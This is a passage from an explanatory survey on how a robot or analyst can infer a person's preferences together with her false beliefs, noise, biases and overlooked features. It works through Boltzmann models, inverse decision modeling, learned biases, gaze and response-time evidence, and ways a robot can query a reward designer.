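She then works out how likely each diner is to go by way of the noodle shop. Someone who loves noodles and thinks the shop has a 90% chance of being open values the trip at 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5, compared with 3 for going straight to the café. The Boltzmann formula turns the difference of 2.5 into a probability.

| Diner | Value of the trip, as she sees it | β = 2 | β = 0.2 |
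|---|---|---|---|
| Loves noodles, thinks the shop is probably open | 5.5 | 99% | 62% |
| Loves noodles, thinks it is probably closed | 1.5 | 5% | 43% |
| Doesn't care for noodles, whatever she believes | 1 | 2% | 40% |

The diner goes by way of the noodle shop. Using Bayes' rule, the analyst multiplies each possible diner's starting probability by the figure in the table and rescales the results to sum to one. The analyst is now 71% sure that the diner loves noodles and 70% sure that the diner expected the shop to be open. The two conclusions depend on each other. The chance that the diner loves noodles is 79% if she expected the shop to be open, but only 53% if she expected it to be closed.

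If an analyst instead assumes that the diner knew the shop was closed, then the trip was worth 1 whatever her taste, so her choice contains no information about noodles. The only remaining explanation is that she chooses unreliably, and the analyst becomes 96% sure that β is 0.2.

The joint model becomes more useful when the analyst also sees what the same diner does with different information. Suppose a sign at the corner now shows whether the shop is open, and the diner always reads it.

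| What the analyst has seen | Loves noodles | Expected the shop to be open on the first visit | β is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| She goes by way of the closed shop | 71% | 70% | 37% |
| She goes straight to the café when the sign says "closed" | 76% | 74% | 49% |
| She goes to the shop when the sign says "open" | 88% | 81% | 63% |

At first, the odd-looking walk is evidence against her reliability. Once the analyst sees her respond sensibly to the sign, the better explanation is that she was reliable but misinformed.

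The full model in Evans and colleagues allows many more values for each unknown and adds a tendency to give in to temptation. It multiplies a reward that is d steps away by 1/(1 + k × d), where k sets how impatient the person is. With k = 1 and steps of one day, $100 now is worth more than $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days. Some of the simulated people foresee that they will change their minds, so they take a longer route to avoid a doughnut shop. Others don't, and they set off for a vegetarian café but end up eating doughnuts.

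Evans and colleagues compared the model's inferences with people's. They showed 50 people three walks by the same character, who ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that he preferred the café, and 54% of the people agreed. A version of the model without temptation inferred that he preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. In another experiment, 71 people wrote explanations of a single walk without being told what the character knew or liked. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. One person wrote that the character had headed for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café. The model's three most probable types of explanation were also the three that people gave most often.

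This shows that people consider false beliefs when they interpret each other, but not that their interpretations are right. The character had no real preferences to check the interpretations against, and the margin of error on the 54% includes an even split. The model's 59% also depends on its assumptions, and rises if heavy noise is given a lower prior probability. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

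*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Ho and colleagues, 2023) extends joint inference from beliefs to construals. Its model observer infers a person's construal and reward together, and the paper found that human observers reason in a similar way. This comes closer to Alice's problem than a model of uncertain beliefs does, because it allows for things she left out altogether. The model observer still needs a list of possible construals in advance. If two combinations of construal and reward predict the same behaviour, its choice between them depends on its starting assumptions.

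Movement can provide more detail than a choice between two routes. Someone who reaches slowly for a cup may see it poorly or may dislike effort. *Probabilistic Inverse Optimal Control for Non-linear Partially Observable Systems Disentangles Perceptual Uncertainty and Behavioral Costs* (Straub, Schultheis and colleagues, 2023) separates such explanations by inferring the noise in a person's senses and movements together with the costs, such as effort, that the person is trying to keep down. Of the two people, only the one who sees poorly has a reason to move in ways that bring better information. The method helps with things a person knows she can't see well, but not with dangers she has never thought of.

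### When the analyst already knows the reward

If the analyst knows what the person is trying to achieve, she has to explain only how the person falls short. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) splits a decision into two steps, turning observations into beliefs and turning beliefs into actions. Errors can enter at either step, so the model has separate settings for how the person's beliefs depart from the evidence and how reliably the person acts on those beliefs.

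One test of the model uses simulated doctors. Half the patients have a disease, and each medical test is right 70% of the time. The reward is -1 for each medical test, 10 for a correct diagnosis and -36 for a wrong one. The chance of disease is 84% after two positive results and 93% after three. One biased doctor treats each result as stronger evidence than it is. Another interprets the results correctly but makes a diagnosis at a lower level of certainty. Both diagnose the disease after two positive results, while a doctor with neither bias waits for a third.

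Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can't tell these doctors apart. It explains their haste by inferring that they care too little about wrong diagnoses. The true penalty for a wrong diagnosis is 3.6 times the reward for a correct one, but the method estimates 2.7 times for one doctor and 2.6 times for the other, a difference well within the margin of error. Jarrett and colleagues' model, given the true reward and 1,000 simulated cases from each doctor, identified each doctor's bias.

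That success depends on knowing the reward, and Alice's robot doesn't have that information. An analyst who didn't know the penalty for a wrong diagnosis might not be able to tell whether a doctor who stops early has one of the two biases or minds mistakes less.

Jarrett and colleagues also applied the model to clinicians' decisions about whether to order brain scans for 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease. The clinicians appeared less optimistic about patients over 75, women and patients with a gene that raises the risk of the disease. But the researchers chose the reward themselves, setting the penalty for a scan at 1 and the value of near-certainty at 2.5 for every patient. If clinicians thought certainty mattered more for some patients, the model could represent that difference in values as a difference in beliefs. Jarrett and colleagues describe their results as an "as-if"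 account of behaviour, not a theory of how clinicians actually think.

Teaching a person a known reward also makes attention harder to measure. Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether Alice tends to forget lava. Telling her that lava is harmful and asking her to write a reward that reflects this reminds her of the lava. Her slips will still appear in the reward she writes, but her oversights may not. The researcher would do better to infer what she wants from an earlier occasion and then give her the task without mentioning lava.

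### Learning the bias from data

All these models require the analyst to list the possible errors beforehand. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) examines whether a neural network could learn how a person errs without such a list. In one example, a student expects to finish a paper in two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. An analyst who models her error as random noise can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later.

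The network takes a map and a reward and predicts what the person will do. Once it is trained, Shah and colleagues hold it fixed and adjust the reward until the predicted behaviour matches what the person did. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, so the method needs further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assume that the person plans in the same way on similar tasks. They also assume either that they know the reward on some of those tasks or that the person is close to optimal. In the second case, they first train the network to imitate a perfect planner and then let it adapt to the person.

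The experiments used 12 kinds of simulated people, six with different ways of planning and the same six with Boltzmann noise added, moving around grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. The network that learned from known rewards was trained on 7,000 examples of the person's behaviour with the reward attached, then inferred the rewards behind 1,000 more. The table gives the reward earned by acting on the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. A network does the planning in all three columns, but in the first two it has learned to imitate a perfect or a noisy planner instead of the actual person.

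| Simulated person | Assumed perfect | Assumed noisy | Learned from known rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% |
| Gives in to temptation without foreseeing it, with noise | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% |
| Overconfident, without noise | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% |

On average, learning the bias was clearly better than assuming the wrong one. The network that started from a perfect planner and had no known rewards also did well, averaging about 85 or 86%. Without that starting point it earned almost nothing, so its success depended largely on the assumption that people are roughly competent.

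The overconfident person's error is the closest to partial observability, because she underestimates the chance of slipping off course. For her, the learned model was worse than the better of the two standard assumptions, with or without noise. Learning can still be useful, because an analyst wouldn't know in advance which standard assumption to choose. But this result suggests that the large average gain came mostly from other kinds of error.

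Replacing an exact planning calculation with a neural network also reduced the share of the reward recovered when the person was perfectly rational, from 98.1% to 86.9%. The exact planner still recovered 97.5% with the overconfident person, although its model of her was wrong. It did badly when people chose noisily, recovering only 8.7% when noise was the person's only fault. Shah and colleagues conclude that robots will need an approach between learning everything and assuming a particular bias, at least until learned planners improve.

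The assumption that a person errs in the same way on similar tasks is doubtful for Alice. β may carry over from one map to another, but what she overlooks can depend on the map. If she forgets lava only when there is a lot of grass to think about, a network trained on simpler maps will have no examples of the mistake. Shah and colleagues call the assumption very strong and suggest inferring people's beliefs as a next step.

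### Eyes, memory, response times and repetition

Evidence besides a person's choices can help show what they noticed. Banerjee and colleagues point out that recent models of drivers' attention use gaze and reaction times, although their own method uses only driving behavior.

With gaze data, an analyst can separate choices that she would otherwise have to average. When Ben noticed the scratches on only half his trips, the analyst put the value of a crate at half a minute instead of a full minute. If an eye tracker records which trips he noticed them on, she can recover both β = 2 and the right weight from those trips.

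But people can look at something without taking it in. If a quarter of Ben's looks fail to register, he takes the damaging route on 31%, rather than 12%, of the trips on which he looked, and the analyst values a crate at 0.7 minutes. People can also take account of things they remember without looking at them. And since attention spills over onto irrelevant neighbours, as da Silva Castanheira and colleagues found, being aware of an object doesn't prove that someone used it in planning.

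Memory tests, like those in Ho and colleagues' mazes, have similar limits. A researcher could ask Alice which terrains were on her map, but only after she has written the reward, because asking earlier would remind her to think about them. If she can't recall any lava, she probably didn't consider it. Recalling it doesn't show that she did, since she may have seen it and still left it out of her thinking.

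Response times provide a different kind of information. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold. If v is how fast the evidence favours the better option, a is the height of the threshold and the noise has a standard size, then

log odds of choosing the better option = 2 × a × v

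average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(a × v)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. Choices reveal only the product of a and v, just as they reveal only the product of β and a weight in the Boltzmann model. Decision times also depend on the ratio of a to v, so the two together determine both. For example, two people may each choose the better option 88% of the time, one with a = 1 and v = 1 and the other with a = 2 and v = 0.5. The second has a weaker preference but thinks more carefully, and she takes four times as long.

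This separates caution from strength of preference, but it doesn't reveal an oversight. If Ben never sees the scratches, they neither change his choice nor slow him down, and the same is true if he sees them and doesn't care. Timing is also less informative in reward design, because the designer may spend hours on one proxy and do many other things in between.

An analyst can measure reliability by repeating a choice, without knowing the reward. If Ben faces the same choice twice and takes route A 88% of the time, his answers will agree 79% of the time. If he takes it 62% of the time, they will agree 53% of the time. Low agreement can come from carelessness, a near tie between the options, or attention that varies between trips, as when Ben notices the scratches half the time. High agreement rules out heavy noise, but Ben may still have missed the same thing both times. Asking Alice to write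 a second reward for the same map would therefore catch many of her slips but few of her oversights.

### Asking the designer

A designer can provide information that a driver or shopper usually can't, because the robot can choose what to ask her. For example, it can ask for more than one reward. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* reports studies in which people wrote a separate reward for each environment, and the robot combined them using the IRD likelihood. In the main studies, 30 people set the reward weights for a grid world and 60 for a simulated robot arm that had to avoid a person and a vase. They took 51.4% less time on average than when they wrote one reward for all the environments, and the resulting behaviour lost 69.8% less reward in new environments.

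These results come from real people, but they don't test for oversights. The researchers showed participants the path the robot should take and asked them to write a reward that produced it. Someone who would otherwise have forgotten the vase could see the path bend around it. Participants could still easily tune the reward badly, and the method reduces that kind of error by combining several attempts.

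A later experiment in the same paper, which bears more closely on attention, varied how many of the five terrains appeared in each environment. Separate rewards worked best when three or four terrains were present. With two or all five, the two methods did about equally well. People may write better rewards when they have fewer things to consider at once, but they may also find three sliders easier to tune than five, even if they have noticed everything. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations.

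Mindermann and colleagues have the robot ask narrower questions. In ordinary IRD, Alice picks the best proxy from a large set, so with five proxies there are five possible answers. If she compares them in pairs, she can reveal her whole ranking, which could be any of 120. Some of these comparisons involve behaviour that neither she nor the robot considers ideal, so the robot can learn about overnight flights even when the best flight on offer leaves by day.

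The robot chooses the question with the largest expected information, which is

uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer given the true reward

The subtraction removes questions whose answers would be mostly noise. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that Alice minds overnight flights or doesn't, and offers her a cheap overnight flight and a more expensive daytime one. If she minds, she picks the daytime flight 90% of the time, and if she doesn't, she picks the cheap one 90% of the time. Her answer gives the robot 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information, where one bit would tell it her preference with certainty. A question that she would answer at random whatever her preference gives it no information.

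The formula assumes that Alice sees everything relevant to the question. If there is an even chance that she misses the symbol for an overnight flight, and she picks the cheap flight 90% of the time when she misses it, her answer gives only 0.15 bits of information. If she picks the cheap flight, a robot that assumes she saw the symbol becomes 90% sure that she doesn't mind overnight flights, when it should be only 64% sure.

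The way the robot asks its question can help. In Mindermann and colleagues' method, the robot can offer complete rewards or ask Alice to set the weights of a few named features while the rest stay fixed, perhaps by moving sliders. A slider labelled "overnight flights" also reminds her that overnight flights exist, so this kind of question is an example of changed visibility and has a real chance of revealing something she forgot.

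In simulations by Mindermann and colleagues, small random questions led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary IRD after as few as five answers, and well-chosen questions did better still. The simulated designer chose noisily, with a β of 0.5 that the robot knew, but never overlooked a feature. The gain therefore came from asking about more of her preferences, and the experiments did not test how well the questions would remind a real person of features she had overlooked. The researchers hoped to run studies with real designers.

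The robot will also ask about a feature only if it is uncertain about it. If it assumes that Alice noticed the lava on her map, it is already almost certain that lava is harmless, so it expects to learn almost nothing from asking about lava and will ask about other things instead. It has good reason to ask about lava if it thinks she may have overlooked it.

Asking about a batch of environments can also help, because a feature that makes no difference on one map may matter on another. If Alice has a 30% chance of noticing lava on each map, independently of the others, she has an 83% chance of noticing it on at least one of five. But on average she will overlook it on three or four of them. If a robot gives all five answers equal weight, those in which she overlooked the lava will outweigh the one or two in which she noticed it. The robot needs to give more weight to the answers that show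 she saw the lava.

The most direct approach is to ask Alice whether she meant to leave lava out. Neither of these studies asked designers what they had considered, though it would be easy to do. Even an unreliable answer would give the robot information it can't get from her reward. But the robot has to know what to ask about. Mindermann and colleagues suggest having the robot design environments as well as questions. It could then add lava to the map before asking, but only if lava is already on its list of things to add.
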